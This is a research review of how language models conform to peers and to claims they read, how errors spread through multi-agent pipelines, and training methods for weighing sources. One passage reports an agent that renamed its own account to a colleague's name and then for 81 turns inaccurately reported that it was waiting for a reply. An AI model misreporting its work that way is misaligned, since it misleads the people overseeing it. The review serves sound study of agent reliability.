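Qu and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in simulated discussions, using 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets. Each model answered alone, saw short replies from six simulated peers, such as "I go with (B)", with no reasons given, and then answered again. The peers had human names such as Mary and Jack, so the experiment measures the effect of agreement, not the effect of knowing that the peers are AIs.

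When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers. When all six were right, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong ones. With a split group, in which three peers were right and the other three each chose a different wrong option, the models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. Unanimous peers thus raised the rate of abandoning right answers by 47.3 percentage points, but the rate of correcting wrong ones by only 18.8. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct.

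This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. In the split group, the right answer already has three votes and no wrong answer has more than one. Making every peer right adds three votes to the right answer, whereas making every peer wrong removes the original three and gives one wrong answer at least five more, a much bigger change. The questions a model first got wrong also tend to be harder.

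The averages also hide very different models.

| Model | Right answers lost, peers split | Right answers lost, all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected, peers split | Wrong answers corrected, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |

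Qwen adopted nearly every unanimous answer, right or wrong, while Gemma ignored most of them. Unanimity made less difference for Mistral, which lost half its right answers even when its peers were split. It increased Mistral's corrections of wrong answers more than its losses of right ones, the reverse of the overall result.

Giving way to six peers can still be reasonable if unanimous peers are usually right. By the break-even formula used earlier, a model that is right 80% of the time and revises at the average rates gains from listening if

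$$\frac{r}{1-r} > \frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.629}{0.515} \approx 4.9$$

which means the unanimous peers must be right more than 83% of the time. Kohli's nine AI judges would pass, since they were right about 91% of the time when they all agreed. But peers that share the model's mistakes would need to be right even more often.

Wrong peers can also make errors look corroborated. When a model had started with a wrong answer and all six peers agreed on a different wrong one, it switched to the peers' answer 56.8% of the time. When the peers were split, only about 20% of wrong answers changed to another wrong answer. A later vote count would show more agreement after these switches, even though the new answers were still wrong. Reid and colleagues list this kind of false consensus among the six main failure modes of organisations' multi-agent systems.

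Qu and colleagues also labelled some peers as authorities, such as a "team leader" or "research director". As the number of labelled peers rose from one to five, the models moved to their answer about 30 percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong. However, the unlabelled peers always supported the opposite side, so each extra label also meant an extra vote, and the test can't separate the effect of authority from that of numbers. Labelling one peer in a split group had a smaller effect, raising the share of right answers lost from 15.6% to 20.6%.

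Prompting models to think step by step reduced how often they abandoned right answers when their peers were unanimously wrong, from 63.9% to 36.5%, but they also accepted fewer corrections. Asking them to reconsider after they had seen their peers' answers reduced losses from 63.9% to 41.2% and corrections from 52.7% to 33.4%. (The starting rates differ slightly from those above because they include prompts with authority labels.) Models asked to reconsider followed their peers less often, mostly because they returned to their first answer. They were no better at telling right peers from wrong ones, since the ratio of corrections to losses barely changed, from 0.82 to 0.81.

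### Peers with a past

Larger models can be much harder to mislead. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested 11 models on 3,299 reasoning questions after six peers had answered. When all the peers were wrong, Qwen2 7B lost 95.3% of its right answers, while Qwen2 72B lost 28.9% and Llama 3.1 70B lost 9.2%. All of these models are well behind the current generation.

Their benchmark, BenchForm, also gives the peers a history. In one version, the peers answer several earlier questions correctly and then get the last one wrong. In another, they do the reverse. The prompts don't reveal which answers were correct. The table shows how often models got a question wrong after answering it correctly on their own, averaged over the largest model in each of five series.

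| Peers' earlier answers | Peers' last answer | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| None shown | Wrong | 23.5% |
| Right | Wrong | 31.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 47.2% |

The last row is the strangest, because the peers *agreed* with the model's own right answer and the model still gave a wrong one almost half the time. Weng and colleagues attribute this to distrust built up over the earlier rounds. Some distrust is reasonable, but it can't justify a change this large. After five wrong answers out of five, the track-record formula from earlier gives the peers a one-in-seven chance of being right. On a four-option question, their support for an answer should then halve its odds, and a model that was 80% sure should still be 67% sure. (The six peers always answer alike, so they count as one.)

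After a single wrong answer, the peers' support for an answer should still slightly raise the odds that it is right. Yet Llama 3 70B lost 62.3% of its right answers after one bad round, not much less than the 69.9% after five. Wrong answers in the context may make further wrong answers more likely, as they did in the running-total experiment. The benchmark can't distinguish this effect from distrust of the peers, because it doesn't test the same history without peer answers to the last question.

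Breaking up the majority helped Llama 3 70B. When three of the six peers switched sides, its losses in the distrust condition fell from 69.9% to 32.6%. But for Qwen2 72B, a single dissenter raised losses to previously reliable peers from about 30% to 40%. Soffer and colleagues found a similar but much smaller effect when one correct human disagreed with six AIs.

Asking a model to double-check its answer had equally unpredictable effects. When previously reliable peers gave wrong answers, the request cut Llama's losses from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen's from 30.5% to 45.0%. The models' own accounts were also unreliable. When Weng and colleagues asked about answers that had shifted with the group, Llama's replies acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen's in only 7 of 260.

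Another benchmark, KAIROS, gives peers a history of agreeing or disagreeing with the model being tested, regardless of who was right. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, found that past agreement makes peers more persuasive. When peers proposed a plausible wrong answer, Qwen2.5 14B kept 67.5% of its right answers if those peers had always disagreed with it, but only 54.0% if they had always agreed with it. Past agreement is weaker evidence of a peer's reliability than a record of correct answers. Peers who agree with a model that is usually right are probably usually right too, but they may also make the same mistakes.

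Song and colleagues report that models generally abandon more right answers after seeing their peers' responses than they correct wrong ones. The experiment's design makes this likely. Each peer is equally likely to support the model's answer, propose a plausible alternative, or propose an easy one. Only the supporting peer is right when the model is right, and only the peer with the easy alternative is right when the model is wrong. Peers are therefore right about a third of the time, so a model that accepts right and wrong claims equally readily will lose accuracy unless it is right less often than that on its own.

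Fine-tuning on correct answers raised the share of wrong answers the models corrected by about 7 points, but reduced the share of right answers they kept by about 16. Reinforcement learning also improved their corrections, while preserving most of their original resistance to giving up right answers. Even with the best setup, average accuracy was lower with peers (60.7%) than alone (65.6%).

### Who reads whom

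When models exchange answers over several rounds, the number of peers each one can read also matters. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had groups of seven agents judge 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. Each agent gave a verdict, a confidence level and a short justification, then read its neighbours' responses. Each agent had between two neighbours, in a ring arrangement, and six, when it could read all six other agents.

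A formula, not the model, set each agent's official verdict after every round. Let *y* be 1 if an agent calls the claim false and 0 if it calls it true, and let *p* be its confidence. The weight α determines how much agent *i* relies on itself rather than its neighbours *j*:

$$s_i = \frac{\alpha\, p_i y_i + (1-\alpha)\sum_j p_j y_j}{\alpha\, p_i + (1-\alpha)\sum_j p_j}$$

The new verdict is "false" if *s* is at least 0.5. Part of the conformity therefore comes from the formula itself. If α is 0.75 and all agents are equally confident, an agent's own verdict counts for 60% of the total when it has two neighbours, so they can't outvote it, but for only 33% when it has six.

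At this setting, groups of GPT-4o agents with two neighbours each took 5.1 rounds on average to agree and were right 79% of the time, compared with 3.4 rounds and 85% for groups with six neighbours each. But Han and colleagues also found that denser networks and heavier reliance on neighbours produced more errors made with high confidence.

The runs with α set to 1 give better evidence about the models themselves. The formula then gives the neighbours no weight, so an agent's verdict changes only if the model gives a different answer after reading the others. Fully connected groups still became unanimous in about three rounds.

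In one published case, seven agents judged the false claim that spiders run towards people for protection when they sense danger. At first, four of them correctly called it false. One of the others suggested that a spider might seek refuge near large objects, and over the next rounds this idea grew into a "nearest-cover" explanation. By the third round all seven agents called the claim true, and their confidences had risen from between 0.55 and 0.63 to between 0.71 and 0.80. The formula can't explain this reversal, because when applied to the opening verdicts it leaves all four sceptics at "false" for any value of α. The plausibility of the explanation, rather than the number of votes, must have persuaded them.

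Han and colleagues also tested a star arrangement, in which one central agent reads the other six and decides alone. The central agent limited accuracy. With GPT-4o in the centre and GPT-3.5 in half of the outer positions, accuracy was 82%. With GPT-3.5 in the centre and GPT-4o in half of the outer positions, it was 77%. The GPT-3.5 centre agreed with 81% of the verdicts from other GPT-3.5 agents and 69% of those from GPT-4o. The researchers see this as a bias towards similar reasoning, but copies of one model tend to give the same answers even when they don't read each other.

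### A false cost figure in a pipeline

In a pipeline, later models may never see the original question's evidence. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed false numbers through four agents that write financial reports:

1. The Researcher extracts figures from a company's official filings.
2. The Analyst calculates changes and ratios, using only the Researcher's text.
3. The Writer turns the analysis into a report of 300 to 500 words.
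4. The Reviewer checks that the report is consistent, without access to the filings.

In the paper's main example, the Researcher's text gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates a rise of 8.3% over the previous year. The Writer reports that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chain disruptions. The Reviewer approves this as well-structured analysis with sound reasoning. The Analyst's calculation implies a cost of about $65.7 billion for the previous year. If that figure was right, Boeing's costs had actually fallen by about 4%.

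The experiment planted 346 such errors in the Researcher's answers to 140 questions, changing most amounts by 15% to 40%. GPT-4o then looked for suspicious claims in each agent's output without seeing the correct figures. It caught 72.0% of the errors in the Researcher's text, 60.4% in the Analyst's, 53.2% in the Writer's and 50.9% in the Reviewer's. A wrong number is apparently harder to spot once later agents have used it in calculations and explanations.

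Part of the decline may have a harmless cause, however, because a judge can't detect an error that is no longer in the report. In a later run with another model, 39% of the false figures had disappeared from the final report without any checks, probably because later agents left them out.

### Checks at every hand-off

That later run used Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four roles and compared three versions of the pipeline. The check was a simple program that compared numbers in the text with reference values.

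| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures surviving in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Consistency rating, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one, but their checks differed in more than timing. The hand-off checks added a correction for the next agent to use, while the final check could only detect errors, because no agent came after it to correct them. The small gap between no check and a final check therefore doesn't measure what a final check could achieve if it sent the report back for revision. The results do show that early checks with corrections work well when the right numbers are available to check against.

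In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the false figure disappeared but the next agent left out the correct one, so the report had a gap. This helps to explain the lower consistency rating. The rating also did not measure accuracy, so a smooth report based on a false figure could score higher than a correct one with a gap.

To predict how many errors would survive, the researchers multiplied the shares that got past each check. The first check missed 24.6%, the second 48.3% and the third 89.3%:

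$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 10.6\%$$

This prediction holds only if a check is as likely to catch an error that earlier checks missed as one they caught, which was not the case here. The three checks together caught 76.9% of the errors, so 23.1% got past all of them, more than twice the predicted share. The second and third checks mostly found errors that the first had already caught. They caught only about 6% of the errors it missed, whereas independent checks would have caught 57%.

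The likely reason is that all three checks were the same program. If it can't match "71200" with "$71.2 billion", it may fail the same way each time. Repeating a check, like adding copies of one adviser, gives little new information. A different kind of check should help more. In this pipeline, the first hand-off was clearly the best place for a check.

(Singh and Pawar compare the prediction with the 16.2% of errors that survived in the final report, which makes it look closer. Errors can also disappear for other reasons, so the 23.1% is the proper comparison.)

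### How much of this is deference?

The spread of the Boeing figure is weak evidence of how much the agents trusted one another, because the Analyst had no answer of its own to abandon. It might have remembered Boeing's real costs from training, but its job was to use only the Researcher's text. A careful human analyst with the same instructions and no access to the filings would probably have made the same calculation.

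The agents could still have raised doubts. When Singh and Pawar asked four models to look for suspicious figures in the Researcher's text, Llama 3 70B flagged 51.4% of the planted errors and Qwen3.5 flagged 87.0%. False percentages were easier to spot than false dollar amounts, because a figure for a company's costs can be off by billions and still look plausible. However, a model that flagged every number would score 100% on this measure, so these rates don't show whether the agents could have raised useful doubts without many false alarms.

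A test of deference would give the Analyst both the filing and the Researcher's false summary, then record which number it used. A second condition could attribute the same summary to a human. If the Analyst used the filing's number, the error in the original pipeline came from missing information, and passing the source along with the summary would fix it.

### When later agents can compare

Errors shrank in a study in which each model saw the original question and all earlier answers. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three models write in turn about ten subjects, including photosynthesis, DNA and the Roman Empire. In 250 chains of three models, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 in the first answer to 0.272 in the last, on a scale from 0 to 1.

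In the published averages, each model's overall score matches the score for one position, so GPT-5.3 apparently always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. The later answers in this comparison might therefore have been better only because Llama makes fewer unsupported claims under this measure.

A smaller test that varied the order of the models helps separate the two effects. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it wrote first and between 0.33 and 0.34 when it wrote last. So reading earlier answers seems to have reduced its unsupported claims by 0.08 to 0.09, a little over half the fall from first to last in the main experiment. The choice of the final model probably accounts for much of the rest.

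Lower scores also came at a small cost in accuracy, which fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the chains of three. Jamshidi and colleagues matched claims between consecutive answers to see what had happened to them:

| What the next model did with a claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected an error | 35.2% |
| Kept an error | 21.3% |
| Weakened an error | 19.4% |
| Deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| Made an error worse | 7.3% |
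| Distorted or removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| Changed it in another way | 1.6% |

Some of the improvement came from deletion, since a model can make fewer unsupported claims by saying less. A later model can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, which *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats as a separate danger. A system that encouraged its agents to doubt everything they read would therefore introduce errors too.

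The two pipelines probably differ mainly in what the later models could check. A model that knows how photosynthesis works can correct a mistake about it from memory, but it can't work out a company's costs from a report that misstates them. The tasks also differ: one set of models rewrote answers to the same question, while the other turned figures into calculations and prose. One study planted its errors, while the other's main results come from errors the models made themselves.

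### Tracing errors through larger systems

Most real systems mix discussion and pipeline, and an error can reach the final answer by several routes. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how far an error would spread by measuring how each agent reacts to a change in its input. They ran the same task with and without a planted error, then measured how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs. Their method multiplies the agents' effects along each route, so if one agent passes on half of a change and the next passes on 80% of what it receives, 40% gets through. It then adds the results for all the routes.

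The researchers tested the prediction method on six arrangements, including voting, debate and a simple sequence, with three Qwen models. Its predictions of how strongly different setups would react had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured reactions, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the final effect directly. How an error spreads thus depends heavily on how individual agents respond and on who reads whom, and developers can measure both before using a system.

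Yu and colleagues also used the method to choose which agent should receive retrieved documents. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more text. The comparison shows that giving an agent a source to consult helps, but not how much the choice of agent matters.

Agents may fail to use the evidence in front of them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems on tasks such as answering questions using web searches. The error behind the failure typically appeared about 18% of the way through the run, long before its consequences became visible. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

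In another example from the same paper, an agent in a simulated software company needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, although its screen had twice shown what was wrong.

These figures don't show how often agents overlook contradictions in general. Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so runs in which an agent noticed an error and fixed it would mostly be missing. Many of the errors were also an agent's own bad decisions or inventions rather than claims it had accepted from another agent. A Claude model labelled the runs after reading each in full, which makes contradictions easier to recognise than they would have been for the agents during the run.

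Based on the labels, restoring an agent's memory to a point before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most of the others the agent would have repeated the same faulty plan. Wang and colleagues judge that independent reviewers who read the neglected evidence could have caught many more of the errors, but they didn't test this by rerunning the tasks.

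## Can models be trained to weigh claims by their source?

Training could change how a model responds to its context, whereas checks at hand-offs and the removal of earlier replies change what it reads. "Source-aware training" can mean teaching a model to cite where its knowledge came from, to learn more from reliable texts than from unreliable ones, or to discount unreliable claims in its context. Success at one doesn't imply success at the others, since a model could cite a conspiracy website correctly and still repeat its claims.

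### Citing the training data

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, taught a small model to name the training document behind an answer. They used TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and trained it in two stages:

1. The model continued its pretraining on 100,000 artificial documents with facts about invented people. Each document had an identifier such as "bro-goo-aus-joh", made from the first three letters of the people's surnames.
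2. The model then practised answering questions, such as where Lora Johnston works, and giving the identifier of the document that contained the answer. The practice questions covered only half of the documents.

The test questions came from the other half. A model pretrained with the identifier after every sentence answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. Putting the identifier only at the beginning or end of each document worked poorly unless the model recited the rest of the document before citing it. The method also needed several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders.

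These results are an early proof of concept on artificial data. All the documents were equally reliable, so the experiment can't show whether knowing a source changes how much a model trusts it. A model that could trace its knowledge to a good reference work might have better reason to resist a contrary claim in its context, but Khalifa and colleagues didn't test this.

### Learning more from reliable statements

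In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) asked whether ordinary training can teach a model which sources to learn from. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of these aliases. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings.

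One tag marked reliable definitions. A definition with this tag might say that "xyz" was Cleopatra, and separate training questions about xyz would have answers that fitted her, such as "queen". The other tag marked unreliable definitions. A definition with that tag might say that "abc" was Socrates, but the answers to questions about abc wouldn't fit him.

In a second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model only on new definitions, some with each tag, with no questions about them. The model's answers to later questions showed that it had learned more from the definitions with the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage rewarded this. They call the effect *implicit meta-learning*, because the model had learned how much to learn from definitions with each tag. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it was stronger in larger models.

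When the researchers asked the model directly whom an alias stood for, definitions with a new tag influenced its answers even more than definitions with the reliable tag, so the model hadn't simply learned to rely on the reliable tag. The researchers couldn't explain this result. When they trained the model on all the data in a single stage, the reliable tag had more influence than the new one.

A tag could also influence the model more than whether the definition was true. In one version, the tags correctly marked definitions as reliable or unreliable only 95% of the time. The model absorbed false definitions tagged as reliable more than true definitions tagged as unreliable.

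This weighing seems to have happened during training, not when the model answered. In the standard version of the experiment, a simple classifier couldn't identify from the model's internal activity which tag an alias's definition had carried, so the model probably wasn't retrieving the source and then using it to accept or reject the definition.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried putting the definitions in the prompt, next to the questions. The model learned to use definitions with the reliable tag and ignore those with the unreliable tag, even for aliases it had never seen. This shows that fine-tuning can teach a model to discount a labelled claim in its context, but the fine-tuning used exactly this kind of prompt. Nobody tested whether a model that had seen the tags only in separate training documents would use them to weigh claims in a prompt.

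### Web addresses as source labels

Real training documents seldom come with a reliability rating, but most have a web address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's domain, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before its text for the first 90% of pretraining. They left the domains out of the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

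A model with 1.6 billion parameters learned faster when its training text included web addresses. After 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), it had the same average benchmark score as a standard model trained on 240 billion. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found that web addresses speed up training, and *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that the domain and the rest of the address each contribute.

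Faster learning doesn't show that the model learned which sites to trust. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string, the benefit was just as large, so the model didn't need to recognise a name like Wikipedia. It may have benefited only from knowing which documents belonged together. But each string always stood for the same site, so the model could still have learned which strings came with useful text. The researchers consider both explanations possible.

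A web address can also change the model's answers. Putting "www.factmonster.com", a trivia site, before commonsense questions raised accuracy from 54.7% to 60.9%, while the address of the message board 4chan lowered it to 53.6%. But an address at the start of a prompt describes the text the model is about to write, so it may only signal what kind of answer to produce. A test of trust would attach the address to a false claim in the context and measure whether the model relied on the claim less.

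There is no evidence yet that learning from labelled web pages makes a model more careful with claims it reads later. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, or study how their method interacts with post-training. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which measures media literacy in language models, suggests that more capable models trained with such labels could learn to judge sources, but describes the existing models as "small proofs of concept that lack modern post-training".

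### Fine-tuning on right and wrong claims

A more direct approach is to train on prompts that contain false claims. Li and colleagues, whose tests found most models "impressionable", fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B (with its reasoning mode off) on 10,000 examples. The questions came from the same commonsense and mathematics collections as their tests. Of the examples, 30% had no outside claim. The rest had claims from a user, a document or both, in various combinations of right and wrong, and the target was always the correct answer. For comparison, they trained other copies on questions without claims.

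After training with claims, Qwen3 kept 67% of its right answers when the outside claim was wrong, up from 18%. Llama improved from 25% to 59%. Practice on the questions explains part of this, since the copies trained without claims also improved, to 31% for Qwen3 and 38% for Llama.

Both models also accepted fewer corrections after the training. When they had been wrong and the claim was right, Qwen3 adopted the claim 65% of the time, down from 92%, and Llama did so 65% of the time, down from 86%. Copies trained without claims still accepted 88% of corrections for Qwen3 and 79% for Llama, so most of the drop came from training on the claims.

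Still, Qwen3 became better at telling helpful claims from harmful ones, so the models hadn't just become more stubborn. Before training, Qwen3 accepted corrections only about 1.1 times as often as it gave up right answers. Afterwards, the ratio was about 2.

The models can't have learned to judge claims by their source. User claims and document claims were right equally often in the training data, so the source label didn't help predict whether a claim was true. The models could only learn to compare a claim with what they already knew and to be more cautious about outside claims in general.

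The improvement carried over to new questions from the same two collections, with claims in the same style. Li and colleagues also ran two general benchmarks, a sample of MMLU-Pro and the hardest problems from MATH. Scores changed by −0.9 to +2.1 points, so the training did little damage to the models' general ability. But these benchmarks contained no outside claims. It remains unknown whether the models would resist a false statement in a long document, a tool result or a message from another AI.

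### Rewarding faithfulness to the context

*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead trains models to follow their context when it contradicts what they learned in training. For example, a company that supplies a new price list wants the model to use it, even if the model learned different prices in training.

The training data contains false contexts. In one example, the context describes the British footballer Bobby Moore as American and names Željko Komšić as President of the United States. The model must name the head of state of Moore's country of citizenship. Training rewards it for answering Komšić and penalises it for answering Charles III.

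The method uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a preferred answer $a$ and a rejected answer $b$ to the same prompt. Let $g$ be the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied an answer's probability. For each pair, training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(a) - g(b)\,]\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

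On questions that depended on a single false fact, Qwen2 7B gave the context's answer 24.0% of the time before training and 74.3% afterwards. Llama 3 8B rose from 35.8% to 69.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone had almost no effect, leaving Qwen2 at 24.8%, so penalising the true answer seems to have been essential.

For the Bobby Moore prompt, Li and colleagues' fine-tuning would reward the same answer that Bi and colleagues penalise. Either choice can be sensible, depending on whether the context is trustworthy, but neither kind of training gives the model information about whether it is.

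More recent methods also separate whether the context supports an answer from whether the answer is true. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trains models using judgments of whether the context supports an answer, "regardless of whether it seems factually correct". This made models more faithful to false contexts in a test they hadn't trained on, with a small loss of accuracy elsewhere. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with two contexts, only one of which has enough information, and rewards the model for answering when the information is there and abstaining when it isn't. This usefully teaches a model to notice missing evidence, but doesn't help it recognize false evidence.

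### Situated faithfulness

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, proposed a goal between these extremes. They call a model *situationally faithful* if it answers correctly whether its context is right or wrong, and they score this as the average of its accuracy in the two cases:

$$SF = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{true}} + \text{Acc}_{\text{false}}}{2}$$

A false context can't supply an answer the model doesn't know, so a model's accuracy with false contexts can be at most its accuracy without a context. Llama 3 8B answered 69.7% of TriviaQA's quiz questions correctly without a context, which limits its SF score to about 85%.

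To improve the score, the researchers trained Llama to reason about which answer to trust:

1. The model answers each question once from memory and once from the context.
2. If its own answer is wrong, the researchers show it a correct context and ask it to explain why the context is right. This explanation becomes the preferred one. They then tell it, falsely, that the context is wrong, and use the resulting explanation as the rejected one.
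3. If its own answer is right, they do the same in reverse, so the preferred explanation defends the model's answer.
4. DPO trains the model to favour the preferred explanations.

One test question asks which city Richard Daley was mayor of for 21 years, and the accompanying document falsely says Philadelphia. Before training, the model recalled that Daley had been mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976 but still answered Philadelphia. After training, it answered Chicago.

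The training also helped against real mistakes that people had made in Reddit posts. With those posts in its context, Llama's accuracy was 43.8% when it reasoned without the training and 71.6% with it. Huang and colleagues also report improvements on question sets that weren't part of the training.

A much simpler rule came close to these results. It keeps the model's own answer if the model's confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise takes the answer from the context. On TriviaQA, this rule scored 73.8% and the trained model 73.2%. Over all six question sets, the trained model scored 62.4% and the rule 58.7%.

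Neither approach helps much with false contexts when the model knows little about the subject. On one set where Llama scored 19.3% on its own, its accuracy with false contexts was 10.7% with a plain prompt and 13.3% after training. Similarly, an agent that reads another agent's notes about an unfamiliar customer has no knowledge of its own to check the notes against, so it would have to rely on information about their source.

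### What resistance costs

The table compares accuracy when the outside claims are all true and when they are all false. The Qwen3 results come from Li and colleagues, and the Llama results from Huang and colleagues, on TriviaQA.

| Model | Version | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Original | 96.7% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | Trained without claims | 96.7% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Trained with mixed claims | 89.6% | 51.7% |
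| Llama 3 8B | Plain prompt | 96.0% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Reasons about which answer to trust | 86.7% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Trained to reason this way | 85.3% | 61.0% |

In both studies, the model that best resisted false claims was also the least accurate when the claims were true. This is because these models detect false claims by checking them against their own imperfect knowledge. If a model is confident in a wrong answer, a true correction conflicts with its knowledge just as an error would.

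Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the claims are true. Compared with the copy trained without claims, Qwen3 gained 30.3 points when claims were false and lost 7.1 when they were true. Training on mixed claims therefore improves its accuracy only if the share of true claims is below

$$\frac{30.3}{30.3 + 7.1} \approx 81\%$$

The same comparison between the trained model and the plain prompt gives 82% for Llama. If 95% of the contexts were true, the plain prompt would score about 92% and the trained model about 84%. The SF score does not reflect this gap because it gives equal weight to accuracy on true and false contexts, as if half of all contexts were false.

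Most of Llama's loss with true contexts came from the reasoning prompt, not the training. Compared with the same prompt before training, the trained model lost 1.4 points with true contexts and gained 27 with false ones, a net gain as long as fewer than about 95% of contexts are true. Better training can therefore reduce how much a model loses with true contexts when it learns to resist false ones. But no fixed level of scepticism suits both a curated reference work and unchecked notes from another model.

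### What developers ask for

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules about commands inside tool results give training a clear target, because the right response to such a command doesn't depend on how accurate the tool is.

The training target is less clear for factual claims, on which Anthropic gives only general advice. Suppose a subagent reports a date that differs from the one the model remembers. A trainer who wanted the model to weigh its sources would need to know how often such subagents are right, and whether they tend to make the same mistakes as the model, before deciding which date to reward. The guidance gives no figures for either.

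### Training with reliability labels

Developers could tell the model how reliable a source is, but current agents make little use of this information. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) added reliability labels to search results and told six models to consider them. The label "Low" modestly reduced how often each model adopted the results. In one set of figures, adoption fell from 81.9% without a label to 78.0% with "Low", and to 80.4% with a stated reliability of 0.10.

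Fine-tuning can make a label far more influential, but models may then follow the label even when it is wrong. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three open models on multiple-choice questions in which "(Reward: 5)" always marked the correct option. When they moved this label to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 16% for models trained on the same questions without labels.

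The label's meaning hardly mattered, since the nonsense word "Florp" worked just as well. Even when told to ignore the label, Qwen3 still followed it on 97% of questions, and Gemma 2 on all of them. The behavior also spread to other kinds of labels. After training with "Reward", Qwen3 chose a wrong option marked "Quality: High" 80% of the time.

A developer could easily miss the problem, because the models still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly on average when there was no label. They still had the knowledge but had stopped using it when a label was present.

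These models had good reason to trust the label completely, because it was never wrong in their training data. In use, however, a label can be out of date, and another model may have written it. A training set in which every "verified" claim is true could therefore make models more vulnerable to contamination.

Models seem much less likely to follow a wrong label if the labels in training were sometimes wrong. In another test, Jia and Wu compared two versions of Qwen3 on science questions. The version trained with labels that were always right followed the label to a wrong answer 94.6% of the time, compared with 5.3% for the version trained with labels that were right only half the time. The second version answered 91% of the questions correctly without a label, so its own answers were more reliable than the labels it was trained with.

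Li and colleagues' data contained many false claims, but the source never indicated which ones they were. Jia and Wu's labels were informative, but in the main experiment they were never wrong. A better training set would combine the two approaches by including sources with different known reliabilities, each making mistakes at its stated rate, even on questions the model can't answer alone. Epistemic Context Learning comes closest, because it trains models to judge their peers from past answers, but one of the peers in its training was always right.

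A fair test of such training would use sources and labels the model hadn't seen before. Otherwise, the model could score well just by memorising which labels to follow.
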